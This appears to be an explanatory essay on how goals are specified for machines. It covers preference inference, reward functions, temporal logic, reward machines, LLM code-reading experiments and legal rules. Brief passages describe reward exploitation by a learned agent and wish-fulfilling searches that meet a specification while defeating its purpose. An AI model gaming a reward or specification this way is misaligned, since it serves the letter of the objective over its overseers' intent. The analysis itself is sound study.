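The chess program shows that behaviour can be strong evidence about a goal, since a program that beats grandmasters is very unlikely to be for adding up invoices. But Dennett also described a case in which a machine's purpose changes while its mechanism stays the same. A vending machine built in the United States accepts quarters, and accepting a worthless metal disc is a mistake. Its owner then ships it to Panama, where it accepts a local coin of the same size and weight as a quarter. If people there install it because it accepts their coin, accepting that coin is now correct and accepting a quarter is a mistake.

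Dennett holds that people's purposes, like those of programs, depend on their history and surroundings, and that an agent has whatever beliefs and desires make good sense of its behaviour. So he would not conclude that a program's real purpose is hidden in its owner's head. If he is right, working out what a person intends is a version of the same problem as working out what a program is for.

### One choice, three people

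The intentional stance relies on an assumption of rationality. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examined how much an observer could learn without it. They describe a person with three mathematical objects:

- A policy π gives the action that the person takes in each situation.
- A reward function R assigns a number from −1 to 1 to each action in each situation, and represents what the person wants.
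- A planner p turns a reward function into a policy, so that p(R) = π. It contains all of the person's skills, biases and mistakes.

The observer knows π and wants to find R. Suppose the only situation is a choice between a and b, and the person picks a. The table gives three explanations.

| Person | Reward for a | Reward for b | How the person chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | takes the action with the highest reward |
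| Perverse | −1 | 0 | takes the action with the lowest reward |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | takes a, whatever the rewards |

Three people always choose a over b. The rational one prefers a, the perverse one prefers b, and the indifferent one has no preference, so their choices don't reveal what they prefer. The same is true of any behaviour. For every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. This is trivial to prove, since the planner can ignore the reward and always produce that policy. Further observation can't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

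Mistakes about R can lead to large losses. Suppose a machine choosing for a person picks a when the true rewards are −1 for a and 1 for b. The person gets 2 less than b would have given, which is the largest possible loss here. Tossing a coin would reduce the worst-case expected loss to 1, and no other method would do better. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem that, for any policy a machine follows, there is some reward function for which its loss is at least half of the worst possible.

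When several theories fit the evidence, people usually apply Occam's razor and prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of it. They show that the three odd-looking explanations are among the simplest available. Applying p to R in any explanation (p, R) that fits the behaviour gives π, and a few more lines of code can construct each row of the table from π. In any reasonable programming language, each of the three is therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest explanation that fits.

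Occam's razor also fails to separate a sensible explanation from its opposite. If we take a realistic account of a person's wants and biases, reverse the sign of every reward, and make the planner pursue the opposite of what it is rewarded for, the new account fits the person's behavior equally well and is almost as short.

Armstrong and Mindermann go further and argue, without proving it, that realistic accounts are more complex than the odd ones. A realistic account has to specify, for example, how strongly an irrelevant number influences what someone will pay for chocolate, and why the influence is weaker for wine. It has to define what counts as a mistake, which people judge differently across cultures and sometimes from one day to the next. The results about simplicity also depend on the choice of language. Somebody could design a language in which the true explanation is a single symbol,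 but they would have to know the explanation first.

In software, a small slip can produce the program that a perverse person would write on purpose. A programmer who wants the most comfortable route but types `min` instead of `max` has written exactly the program that someone who wanted the least comfortable route would write correctly. A colleague who reads the line will probably suspect a mistake, because she knows that few travellers want an uncomfortable journey.

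People judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that observation alone can't supply these assumptions. They don't conclude that preferences are unknowable, but any machine that learns goals from people needs some of these assumptions too.

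### Words have the same problem

Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) gives a reason to doubt that the trouble lies with code and that a sentence in English would settle what a program is for. Suppose someone has never added numbers as large as 57. Kripke defines an operation called "quus", which gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. All her past answers fit both operations. When she now says that 68 plus 57 is 125, a sceptic asks how she knows that she didn't always mean quus by "plus", in which case the answer is 5.

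She can't reply that she had a rule in mind, such as counting two heaps together, because the sceptic will ask the same question about "counting". She also can't point to how she is disposed to answer, because she is disposed to make mistakes with long sums, and those mistakes don't show that she means something other than addition. As Kripke argued, a machine that embodies the rule wouldn't help either, because real machines break down. Whether a machine that prints 5 has broken down or is correctly computing quus depends on what its designer intended.

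Kripke's puzzle applies equally to every language, including natural language. "Add the tax" has a finite history of use, just as f has a finite history of runs, and neither history settles every future case. The puzzle therefore can't explain why a shop assistant usually understands "add the tax" but would have to guess what f is for.

The philosopher Paul Grice offered an explanation of this in "Logic and Conversation" (1975). A driver says he is out of petrol, and a passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner. She hasn't said that the garage is open or sells petrol, but the driver concludes that she thinks so, because he assumes she is trying to help and her reply would otherwise be pointless. Hearers work out what speakers intend by combining their words with the shared situation and an assumption of cooperation. Armstrong and Mindermann found that behaviour alone does not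 supply this kind of assumption.

A computer running f doesn't check whether a price already includes the tax, so it returns 144 for a price of 120 that does. An assistant told to "add the tax" would see "tax included" on the label and stop, because she relies on the situation at least as much as on the words. A programmer can read code the same way. If she finds f in an invoicing program, next to a line that reports a sixth of each payment to the tax office, she will work out what f is for, because a sixth of the final price is exactly the tax that f adds.

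Grice's method works only to the extent that speaker and listener share background knowledge, which Wolfram's visitor from a thousand years ago would lack. Natural language therefore conveys purposes better than formal languages do mostly because its listeners usually already know a great deal about what people want.

### Names, comments and tests

Working code also contains plenty of natural language. Most programmers would call f something like `price_with_tax`. Changing such a name throughout a program doesn't alter its results, so experimenters can remove the names and see how much less a reader understands.

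Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, compared how four large language models summarised programs with and without their original names. Given a program for the game Minesweeper with its names intact, GPT-4o described the game and how to win it. Without the names, it described updates to a grid line by line and did not identify the game. Another copy of GPT-4o graded the summaries for a collection of such programs from 0 to 100. Removing the names lowered GPT-4o's score from 87.3 to 58.7. DeepSeek V3's score fell the least, from 87.7 to 76.7.

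For solutions to programming contests, however, where names are often single letters anyway, no model lost more than six points. A function that makes each letter of a string match its counterpart at the other end produces palindromes, and in a contest there is nothing more to know about its purpose. To see what a Minesweeper program is for, a reader also has to connect the grid to a human pastime.

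But part of the loss comes from the models' weaknesses. Le and colleagues also asked them to predict a program's output, which does not depend on the names. DeepSeek V3's accuracy on complicated programs still fell from 90 to 69 percent when hard-to-distinguish strings replaced the names. The names may have helped models recall familiar code. When the team supplied new inputs, Llama 4 Maverick gave the output for the old input on nine contest programs with their original names, but on only three to five with altered names. *Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026) describes a small model that, given the name `binomialCoefficient`, answered from the well-known formula without tracing the program.

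Language models misread code more often when its names are misleading than when they are missing. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, asked four models whether a description matched a piece of code. The models were right 78 to 94 percent of the time with the original names, but only 57 to 73 percent with names from an unrelated program, where guessing would score 50. In another test, the models had to choose between the correct description and that of the program the names came from. Three of the four chose correctly at least 98 percent of the time when the names were neutral placeholders such as `var0`, but all four fell to between 52 and 79 percent with the misleading names. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 kept wrong but plausible names when it reconstructed scrambled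 code.

Experienced programmers may depend less on names. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) compared models with 50 computer science students who had predicted the outputs of short programs. When names were misleading, the beginners' accuracy fell from 34 to 26 percent, while the most experienced students' rose from 40 to 56 percent. The groups were small, and predicting a program's output is different from recognising its purpose.

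The high scores with placeholders show that structure alone is often enough to rule out an unrelated description. Shen and colleagues tested models from 2024 and earlier, so newer models may infer more from structure. But choosing between two unrelated descriptions is easier than deciding whether f adds a tax, a margin or a safety factor. No model, however capable, could decide that from the code without names or context, because the three programs are the same.

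These experiments also bear on Wolfram's claim that people can read his language. He lists FindShortestTour and ImageIdentify among the functions he designed for people to understand, and both names are English phrases without the spaces. The computer would run the functions just as well if they were called `func0` and `func1`, but a person would then need the manual. Some of the clarity he credits to computational language therefore comes from the English in its function names.

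Names and comments are also unreliable, because no machine checks that they are true. If the tax rose to 21 percent, a function called `price_with_tax` that still multiplied by 1.2 would run exactly as before.

Tests are different, because a machine does check them. A programmer might add the line `assert f(100) == 120`, which stops the program with an error if f gives any other result. This line is a small specification that the code can fail to meet. But the shop, the wholesaler and the engineer could each have written the same line, so it does not show what f is for.

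## Formal languages for stating goals

The line `assert f(100) == 120` specifies a result but not the steps to reach it. Other formal languages do the same for behaviour over time, such as a robot's movements around a flat. A person writes a formal objective, and a learning algorithm searches for a policy that scores well on it. Researchers have proved a good deal about which goals these languages can state, that is, pick out exactly the wanted outcomes.

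### One errand in three languages

Suppose a household robot has to visit the bin and then return to its charger without entering the nursery. The flat is a grid of squares, and the robot moves one square at a time. In reinforcement learning, where a machine learns by trial and error, the usual model of such a situation is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. Here the state is the square the robot is on.

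A reward function R gives a number for each step, which may depend on the state, the action and the state that follows. The return of a whole run is

G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The best policy is the one with the highest expected return.

A simpler goal is to reach the charger while staying out of the nursery, with a reward of 1 for arriving and a discount factor of γ = 0.9. If the robot goes through the nursery, it arrives on its third step, for a return of 0.81. The route around the nursery takes ten steps and returns only 0.39, so the designer has to add a penalty for entering the nursery. If the robot would enter on its second step, a penalty of 0.4 lowers the shortcut's return to 0.45, which is still higher than 0.39. A penalty of 0.5 lowers it to 0.36, and the robot goes around. But if someone moves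 a sofa and the route around becomes twelve steps, its return falls to 0.31, and the best route is through the nursery again.

A designer who wanted to forbid a robot from entering the nursery had to assign a numerical penalty for entering instead. A penalty of 1 would keep the robot out, however long the detour. But if its wheels sometimes slip, so that any trip might end in the nursery, a large enough penalty makes it best for the robot never to set off.

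The full errand is harder to express with a reward function of this kind, which researchers call Markov because each reward depends only on the latest step. The robot's square doesn't show where it has been, so the function can't reward reaching the charger only when the robot has already been to the bin. If the routes to and from the bin share a corridor, a policy that fixes one action for each square can't carry out the errand, because the robot would have to move in opposite directions from the same square.

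Linear temporal logic, or LTL, describes whole sequences of events. Its formulas are built from propositions that are true or false at each step, such as "bin" for "the robot is at the bin". They combine these with the usual signs of logic and four operators:

- ○p ("next"): p is true at the next step.
- □p ("always"): p is true now and at every later step.
- ◇p ("eventually"): p is true now or at some later step.
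- p U q ("until"): q is true now or at some later step, and p is true at every step before that.

The errand then fits on one line:

◇(bin ∧ ◇charger) ∧ □¬nursery

To also keep the robot off the charger until it has been to the bin, one can add ¬charger U bin. *Skill Machines* (Nangue Tasse, Jarvis and colleagues, 2022) uses a formula of almost the same form to send a simulated robot to a button and then to a cylinder while it avoids blue regions.

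A run either satisfies a formula or doesn't, so one policy ranks above another if it is more likely to satisfy the formula. Nobody has to choose a numerical penalty for entering the nursery, but the ranking doesn't reflect how badly a run fails or how well it succeeds. Putting one wheel over the nursery threshold counts the same as spending an afternoon inside, and a robot that takes a week to reach the charger does as well as one that takes a minute.

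A reward machine combines numbers with a limited memory. It has a finite set of machine states, one of which is the starting state. At each step, one rule determines the next machine state from the current one and the propositions that are true, and another rule determines the reward. For the errand, the machine needs only these changes of state:

| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
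|---|---|---|---|
| bin not yet visited | robot reaches the bin | bin visited | 0 |
| bin visited | robot reaches the charger | finished | 1 |
| either of these | robot enters the nursery | failed | 0 |

After any other event, the machine state stays the same and the reward is 0. The rewards are Markov only when we consider the robot's square together with the machine state. Standard learning algorithms therefore still work, though in a flat of 100 squares the robot has to learn what to do in 200 situations. Because the robot takes the machine state into account, it can go one way along the corridor before visiting the bin and the other way afterwards.

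### Two rooms, one colour

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that some goals have no Markov reward function, using an example with only two states and two actions. In a household version of the example, a robot paints the kitchen and then the hall, each in white or cream. The owner likes both colours equally but wants the rooms to match. The robot's state is just the room it is in, so its reward for painting the hall can't depend on which colour it used in the kitchen.

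A Markov reward function can assign four numbers here: k_w and k_c for painting the kitchen white or cream, and h_w and h_c for the hall. Each colour scheme has a return:

| Kitchen | Hall | Return |
|---|---|---|
| white | white | k_w + γh_w |
| cream | cream | k_c + γh_c |
| white | cream | k_w + γh_c |
| cream | white | k_c + γh_w |

The returns of the two matching schemes add up to k_w + k_c + γ(h_w + h_c), and so do the returns of the two mixed schemes. If both matching schemes have the highest possible return, M, then the mixed returns also add up to 2M. Neither can exceed M, so both must equal M. Any reward function that makes both matching schemes optimal therefore makes both mixed schemes optimal too. The same problem arises if the owner slightly prefers white but still ranks both matching schemes above both mixed ones. The matching returns would then have to add up to more than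 the mixed returns, which is impossible because the two sums are equal.

The same thing happens in any Markov decision process. Whether an action is optimal in a state depends on that state and what can follow from it, not on which action the robot chose elsewhere. If "always a" and "always b" are both optimal from every starting point, then a and b are both optimal in every state, so a policy that mixes them is optimal too. Therefore, no Markov reward function can express the goal "do the same thing everywhere".

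In Abel and colleagues' version of the task, the agent must choose a different action in each of the two states. Swapping the names of the actions in one state turns this into the matching task. They also mention a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is.

Temporal logic can express the painting task, because □white ∨ □cream is true of exactly the runs in which the robot uses only one colour. A reward machine can express it too, starting in a state for "nothing painted" and moving to "kitchen white" or "kitchen cream" after the first room. Painting the hall then earns a reward of 1 if the colour matches the machine state and 0 otherwise. Both matching schemes return γ and both mixed schemes return 0. The robot can still mix optimal actions freely, but the machine state now records the kitchen's colour, which determines the optimal colour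 for the hall, so no mixture produces mismatched walls.

The designer could get the same result by including the kitchen's colour in the robot's state, and a reward machine is a systematic way to do that. The reward could also depend on the entire history, but a robot with four possible moves has about a trillion possible histories of 20 moves. A reward machine stores only the part of the history that matters for the task, provided that somebody has worked out which part that is.

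To see how common the problem is, Abel and colleagues generated random tasks in small environments, most with four states and three actions. Each task was a set of acceptable policies. In nearly every setting, no reward function could express some of the tasks, and such tasks were more common when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. Random sets of policies don't resemble human wishes much, so these results don't show how often a real goal would fail. But plenty of ordinary wishes have the same form as the paint example. For instance, an editor may accept British or American spelling as long as each article uses only one.

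Abel and colleagues also found an efficient algorithm that, given a complete description of the environment, constructs a suitable reward function whenever one exists. They proved that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of two environments but no single function that works in both.

### When a reward is enough

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, proposed that maximizing expected total reward covers "all of what we mean by goals and purposes". This is known as the reward hypothesis. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly what has to be true of goals for it to hold. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. Because outcomes can be uncertain, the preferences also cover lotteries, which give each of several histories some probability.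 The preferences have to meet five conditions:

1. Completeness: of any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
2. Transitivity: someone who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
3. Independence: someone who prefers A to B also prefers a lottery between A and C to the same lottery with B in place of A.
4. Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
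5. Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1, which depends only on t.

The first four come from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. They guarantee that a utility function u exists whose expected value ranks all the lotteries. But u may depend on the whole history, so these four conditions don't guarantee a Markov reward. Bowling and colleagues proved that preferences meet all five conditions exactly when there are a reward r(t) and a discount γ(t) for each step such that

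u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h),

where t·h is the history h with the step t in front.

The owner of the two rooms violates the fifth condition. Let A be painting the hall white and B painting it cream. For any first step t, the condition requires

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)(u(A) − u(B)).

Since γ(t) can't be negative, the first step may shrink the difference between A and B but can't reverse it. Yet the owner prefers A after a white kitchen and B after a cream one. Including the kitchen's colour in the record of each step in the hall removes the conflict, because painting the hall white beside a white kitchen is then a different step from painting it white beside a cream one.

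Some attitudes to risk need the same repair. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses 0 or 1 itself. Someone who dislikes variation enough will want it to choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. If the score is the average total minus c times the variance, choosing the opposite scores higher than always choosing 1 whenever c is greater than 2. But the agent needs to know the first number to choose its opposite, so the state has to include that number.

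Extra memory doesn't help when preferences violate one of the first four conditions. Suppose an owner wants a robot to clean as many rooms as possible, provided that its chance of breaking something is no more than 10 percent a day:

| Mode | Rooms cleaned | Chance of a breakage |
|---|---|---|
| fast | 6 | 20% |
| careful | 4 | 10% |
| off | 0 | 0% |

Only the careful mode and the off mode are within the limit, so the owner prefers careful to fast. Now suppose a coin toss decides each morning whether the robot runs. Careful mode cleans two rooms on average, with a 5 percent chance of a breakage, while fast mode cleans three, with a 10 percent chance. Fast mode is now within the limit and cleans more, so the owner prefers fast to careful, which violates independence.

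No single penalty per breakage would produce both choices. Careful beats fast only if the penalty is worth more than 20 rooms, and with that penalty careful also wins on the coin-toss plan. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that independence can fail whenever someone maximizes one quantity subject to a limit on another. A yearly budget for breakages works in the same way as the owner's rule, and it isn't obviously irrational to have one, though one could object that the rule is bad because the coin doesn't make fast mode any safer on the days when it runs.

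Continuity fails for an owner who would not accept even the smallest chance of harm to a baby for a clean floor. Some theorists drop this condition and score outcomes on several scales, so cleanliness matters only when options are equally safe. An owner who applied such a ranking literally might never switch the robot on, because doing so could slightly increase the risk to the baby.

Completeness requires people to prefer one of any two outcomes or be indifferent between them, but people often have no view. The shop in the catalogue example had probably never weighed sending a customer two catalogues against the cost of checking its records.

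Other wishes are modal, meaning that they concern what could happen rather than what does. An owner may want the robot always to be able to get back to its charger, even when it has no need to go there. In one flat, a designer could list the squares from which the robot can't get back and penalize it for entering them. But the list depends on the layout and which doors are shut, so the same reward function can fail in another flat. Temporal logic, as defined above, doesn't capture the wish either. The nearest formula, □◇charger, requires the robot to actually return again and again.

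Bowling and colleagues' definition of a goal excludes some wishes of this kind. If the nursery door is always shut, a robot that would go through an open door produces the same histories as one that would not. Their definition treats the two robots as equally good, but a parent might not. Their theorem therefore settles the reward hypothesis only for people whose purposes amount to preferences between histories.

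### What greater expressiveness costs

*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares how much 17 formal languages for stating goals can express. One language counts as at least as expressive as another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. The comparison uses whole rankings rather than only the best policy because training often fails to find the best policy, and the objective then has to distinguish between imperfect ones.

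Markov rewards are one of many limited options. Subramani and colleagues proved that each of five languages can express a task that the other four can't. The five include linear temporal logic, reward machines and long-run average reward, which is unaffected by anything that happens only for a limited time.

A small example shows how LTL and reward machines differ. Suppose one policy reaches the charger on step 3, another on step 10, and a third never reaches it, and an owner ranks them in that order. A discounted reward produces this ranking. But if nothing in the flat is random, an LTL formula is either true or false of each policy, so it can sort the three into at most two groups.

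Conversely, the formula ◇charger ("eventually reach the charger") scores behavior in a way that no reward machine with discounted rewards can. Consider a robot that waits by the door and sets off for the charger each minute with probability ε. It is certain to get there eventually if ε is positive, however small, but never will if ε is zero. The formula therefore gives every positive ε the same top score and gives zero the bottom score. A discounted return can't do this because it changes continuously with ε, so if it is the same for every positive ε, it must also have that value at zero.

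Software can nevertheless translate many temporal formulas into reward machines, and Nangue Tasse and colleagues rely on this. The machine gives a reward of 1 when the run satisfies the formula. But discounting can then favour a fast, risky route over a slow, certain one. At γ = 0.9, a route that reaches the charger in two steps but works only 80 percent of the time has an expected discounted reward of 0.72, whereas a certain route of ten steps has 0.39. Under the formula, the certain route is better because it always reaches the charger. Nangue Tasse and colleagues avoid the conflict by assuming that actions have no random effects, which is a strong assumption for a real robot.

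The most expressive languages in Subramani and colleagues' comparison, such as a direct ranking of all policies, can state everything the languages below them can. The researchers suspect that none of these top languages is practical to optimise in general. A direct ranking is also impractical to write, because somebody would have to put all the policies in order. Ten states and four actions already give more than a million policies that fix one action for each state.

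Learning a reward function from people's judgements of behaviour, instead of writing one by hand, doesn't necessarily avoid these limits. Subramani and colleagues point out that many methods for doing this produce a model that assigns a number to each step. Such a model is itself a Markov reward function, so it can't represent a wish for matching walls, however many judgements people supply.

More recent work extends what reward machines can express. An ordinary reward machine can't state the task "take some plates out of the cupboard, then put the same number back" for every number of plates. If it has k states, two of the counts from 0 to k must lead to the same state, and the machine treats them alike from then on. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) replaces the fixed states with the Runtime Monitoring Language,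 which was originally designed for checking software while it runs and can store a number and compare it with others later.

Donnelly and colleagues tested the idea on a small grid of letters. An agent received a number N between 1 and 10, then had to visit B, then C, and then visit D N times. Their agent learned the task for every N. Another approach, which used counters, failed when N was greater than 3, but only because the experimenters had not defined its inputs for larger numbers. One version of that approach learned faster when N was small.

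The new language keeps the specification short, but stored numbers have no upper limit, so there may be infinitely many situations to learn about. In that case, the usual guarantee that learning will converge on the best policy no longer applies. Donnelly and colleagues kept their experiments finite, so they didn't test how much this matters in practice.

Another extension of temporal logic adds degrees of satisfaction to truth values. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026) uses a logic whose formulas refer to measured quantities and periods of time, such as "always stay more than 30 centimetres from the cot" or "reach the charger within ten minutes". For "distance greater than 30", the degree is the distance minus 30. "Always" takes the lowest degree over the period, "eventually" takes the highest, and "and" takes the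 lower of two degrees. A robot that never comes closer than 45 centimetres scores 15, and one that comes as close as 28 centimetres scores −2. A learning algorithm can use these scores to distinguish narrow failures from bad ones.

Gómez Ruiz and colleagues use these formulas to trigger changes of state in a reward machine. In one of their tasks, an agent on a grid has to pick up a key before it opens a door. They argue that the resulting machines are easier for people to read than the large ones produced by translating a whole formula. They prefer formulas about short periods, because the score for a long one may remain uncertain until the episode ends.

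The degrees again raise the problem of how to weigh rules against each other, however. Suppose a second rule says that the battery must always stay above 20 percent. If the robot is 15 centimetres from the limit around the cot at its closest, and its battery drops to 22 percent at its lowest, its overall score is 2, the smaller of the two margins. If the designer measures distance in metres, the same run scores 0.15, because the distance margin is now the smaller number. The choice of units doesn't affect whether the run satisfies the formula, but it does affect what the robot should improve first, so somebody still has to decide how many centimetres are worth one percent of the battery.

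### Who decides that the room is clean?

All the results so far concern what people can build from propositions they already have. The formula ◇clean means that the room is clean at some point, and its semantics are exact once something determines whether "clean" is true at each step. In a reward machine, a separate labelling function does this by listing the propositions true in each state of the environment. More operators or unlimited memory would not help people write that function.

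In most research on these languages, programmers write the labelling function by hand, using a simulator's exact record of where everything is. In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025) tried to learn the function from examples, much as Wolfram proposed for fruit. They trained a classifier to predict which propositions were true at each moment, using labelled recordings of an agent's behaviour. A person could then write any reward machine using the same propositions, and the agent would learn the task from rewards it computed with the classifier.

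One of their test environments was a grid of coloured shapes that the agent saw as an image, with five propositions, one for each of three colours and two shapes. The recordings came from an agent that moved at random. The agent then learned to visit a red, a green and a blue triangle in that order, and to visit a red, a blue and a green object while avoiding all triangles. It succeeded every time at both tasks. On a harder task with all six objects and rules about their order, it scored an average of 0.94 out of 1.

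The other environment was a simulated robot arm with two drawers and three boxes. No recording showed the arm handling more than one box, yet it learned to do better than any recording at picking up all three in turn. It did less well, averaging 0.61 out of 1, when it had to find a green box that might be in a closed drawer and then lift it.

The structure of the formal language seems to explain much of this success. Li and colleagues also trained a network to predict the rewards for each whole task directly. Even with the list of tasks given in advance, its average score was zero or below on every task. In the robot environment, this network led to behaviour with a high predicted reward but almost no reward according to the true labels, an example of the reward exploitation examined in the next section.

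The agent also needed a measure of its progress, because random arm movements hardly ever open a drawer. Li and colleagues trained estimates of how close the agent was to making each proposition true or false, then combined them for each task. Five propositions need only ten such estimates, even though "and", "or" and "not" can combine the propositions into more than four billion logically different conditions. Without this guidance, the agent scored zero on all the robot tasks.

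These experiments give good evidence that a machine can learn a few simple propositions and then use them in new tasks. They are weaker evidence about propositions such as "the room is clean". Li and colleagues produced their labels with a handwritten function and measured success against the same function, so "red" and "drawer open" already had exact definitions before the learning began. Li and colleagues suggest that people could supply the labels instead, but acknowledge that ambiguity in the propositions would remain a concern.

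Two flatmates who labelled the same photographs might disagree about whether a room with a clear floor and dusty shelves is clean. If the robot learned from one of them, ◇clean would require it to dust, but if it learned from the other, it could stop once it had cleared the floor. If the flatmates wanted the room cleaned because a visitor was allergic to dust, both sets of labels might be wrong, since the photographs wouldn't show the dust under the bed.

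## What a formal rule leaves out

The flatmates disagreed about what "clean" meant, but a rule can also miss its purpose when nobody disputes its words. Legal philosophers have argued about this since 1958, when H. L. A. Hart and Lon Fuller debated an imaginary rule, "no vehicles in the park", in the *Harvard Law Review*. As a predicate, the rule is short:

forbidden(x) ↔ vehicle(x) ∧ in_park(x)

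Suppose a council made the rule to keep visitors safe. The table applies it to four things in the park.

| Thing in the park | vehicle(x) | forbidden(x) | What the council would want |
|---|---|---|---|
| family car | true | true | forbid |
| ambulance collecting an injured child | true | true | allow |
| army truck mounted as a war memorial | true | true | allow |
| galloping horse | false | false | forbid |

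The rule wrongly bans the ambulance and the truck, and wrongly allows the horse. The truck example comes from Fuller, and later writers often add the ambulance.

Hart thought that "vehicle" has a core of settled meaning that includes ordinary cars, so people can tell that the rule bans cars without asking why the council made it. In his view, judges need other guidance only in a "penumbra" of doubtful cases, such as bicycles and roller skates. Fuller replied that readers always rely on a rule's purpose, though often without noticing. He thought the memorial did not break the rule, even though the truck is plainly a vehicle.

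The legal scholar Brian Tamanaha (2008), in *Revisting Hart v. Fuller*, saw a strong consensus in Hart's favor. A reviewer for the legal journal Jotwell also sided with Hart at first, but was surprised to agree with Fuller after reading a careful essay on the debate. Ordinary readers seem to use both a rule's text and its purpose. *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park* (2020) describes experiments in which both influenced whether people thought someone had broken a rule, though the text had more influence overall.

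A program that evaluates the predicate has no penumbra of unclear cases, because somebody has already decided whether vehicle(x) is true of each object. It also has no information about safety. If Hart is right, the formula states the council's rule correctly, and the rule is bad. If Fuller is right, the formula states a different rule from the council's. In both cases, the program's output is that the council must remove the memorial.

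The obvious repair is to add exceptions:

forbidden(x) ↔ vehicle(x) ∧ in_park(x) ∧ ¬ambulance(x) ∧ ¬memorial(x)

Now an ambulance crew can take a short cut through the park on the way to lunch, but a fire engine still can't enter.

### Fifty-two programs for one speed limit

A rule about a number should be easier to formalize than one that uses a vague word like "vehicle". Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti tested this in "Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?" (2013). They asked 52 programmers, each working alone, to write a program that issues speeding tickets. Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) describes the programmers as third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy. The programmers had two weeks, a record of a Toyota Prius's speed on a commute of about an hour, and a dataset with the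 speed limits.

The researchers told one group to implement the letter of the law and another to implement its intent. A third group worked from a detailed written specification that a computer scientist and an attorney had checked. The researchers also explained the specification aloud.

For the same journey, the programs issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit, according to *Strict-ish liability?*, a Practical Ethics blog post about the experiment. Reasonable programs could easily differ this much. Suppose a sensor takes one reading a second, and a car does 33 miles an hour in a 30 zone for a minute. A program that treats each reading as an offence issues 60 tickets. A program that treats an unbroken stretch of speeding as one offence issues one ticket, or two if the car slows to 30 for a second halfway through. A program that allows a margin of 5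 miles an hour issues none.

All these programs compare the same two numbers, but they differ in what they count as a single offence. This hardly mattered when a police officer with a speed gun took one reading per car. Some of the variation presumably came from the instructions, since students told to follow the law's intent could tolerate small infractions. But the instruction to "follow the letter of the law" didn't cover how to count consecutive readings, so programmers who received it still had to decide for themselves.

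The researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs. All said no except one, who would agree if she could build in a secret exemption for herself. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports this from the team's presentation. The data showed that the car exceeded the speed limit on hills even with its cruise control set to that limit.

Hartzog, Conti and colleagues argue in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (2015) that legislators wrote many laws implicitly assuming that the police would be lenient and use discretion, so perfect enforcement would change what those laws do even if their wording stayed the same. They propose that an agency that automates one stage of enforcement should keep or add human judgement at another. But officers can use their discretion unfairly, as audience members pointed out at the 2013 presentation.

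Programmers can instead write the leniency into the rule. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey of methods for self-driving cars, describes one system that adds a 5 percent tolerance to speed limits to match real enforcement. Another replaces Germany's legal requirement of a "sufficient distance" with a rule of thumb from court practice, which sets the distance in metres at half the speed in kilometres an hour (50 metres at 100 km/h). These rules are closer to what people expect, but they are still thresholds, so a driver doing 53 in a 50 zone on the way to hospital is over the limit even with the tolerance.

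Sometimes the people who automate a rule change it on purpose, even when the rule is clear. *Inside Baseball* (2026) describes an example in baseball's automated system for calling balls and strikes. The rulebook defines the strike zone as a solid region above home plate, but the machine checks only a flat rectangle halfway across the plate. A pitch can therefore pass through part of the official zone and still count as a ball.

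A rule can also allow what its authors wanted to prevent. A 2006 European regulation requires lorry drivers to take regular breaks so that they don't fall asleep at the wheel. *Le Nozze di Giustizia* (2024), a study of law and logic, constructs a pattern of driving with very short rests that the regulation permits, though nine hours of it would leave a driver exhausted. The study suggests that the legislators never thought of this pattern. Few drivers would think of it either, but a scheduling program set to maximize legal driving time would probably find it.

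### A wish for distance

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, used a thought experiment to show what happens when something searches this hard. He imagined an Outcome Pump, a machine that resets time until a specified outcome occurs. Its user's mother is trapped in a burning building. The pump doesn't understand English, so the user selects the mother's body from a scan and makes a reset less likely the further her body is from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body far from the centre, which meets the specification but doesn't save her.

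The user can add that she must be alive, but she might then survive with terrible injuries. If the user adds a condition about injuries, the pump might meet it in a way that kills the neighbours. Yudkowsky concluded that no wish is safe unless it contains the whole of human morality, because the pump can sacrifice anything the wish leaves out.

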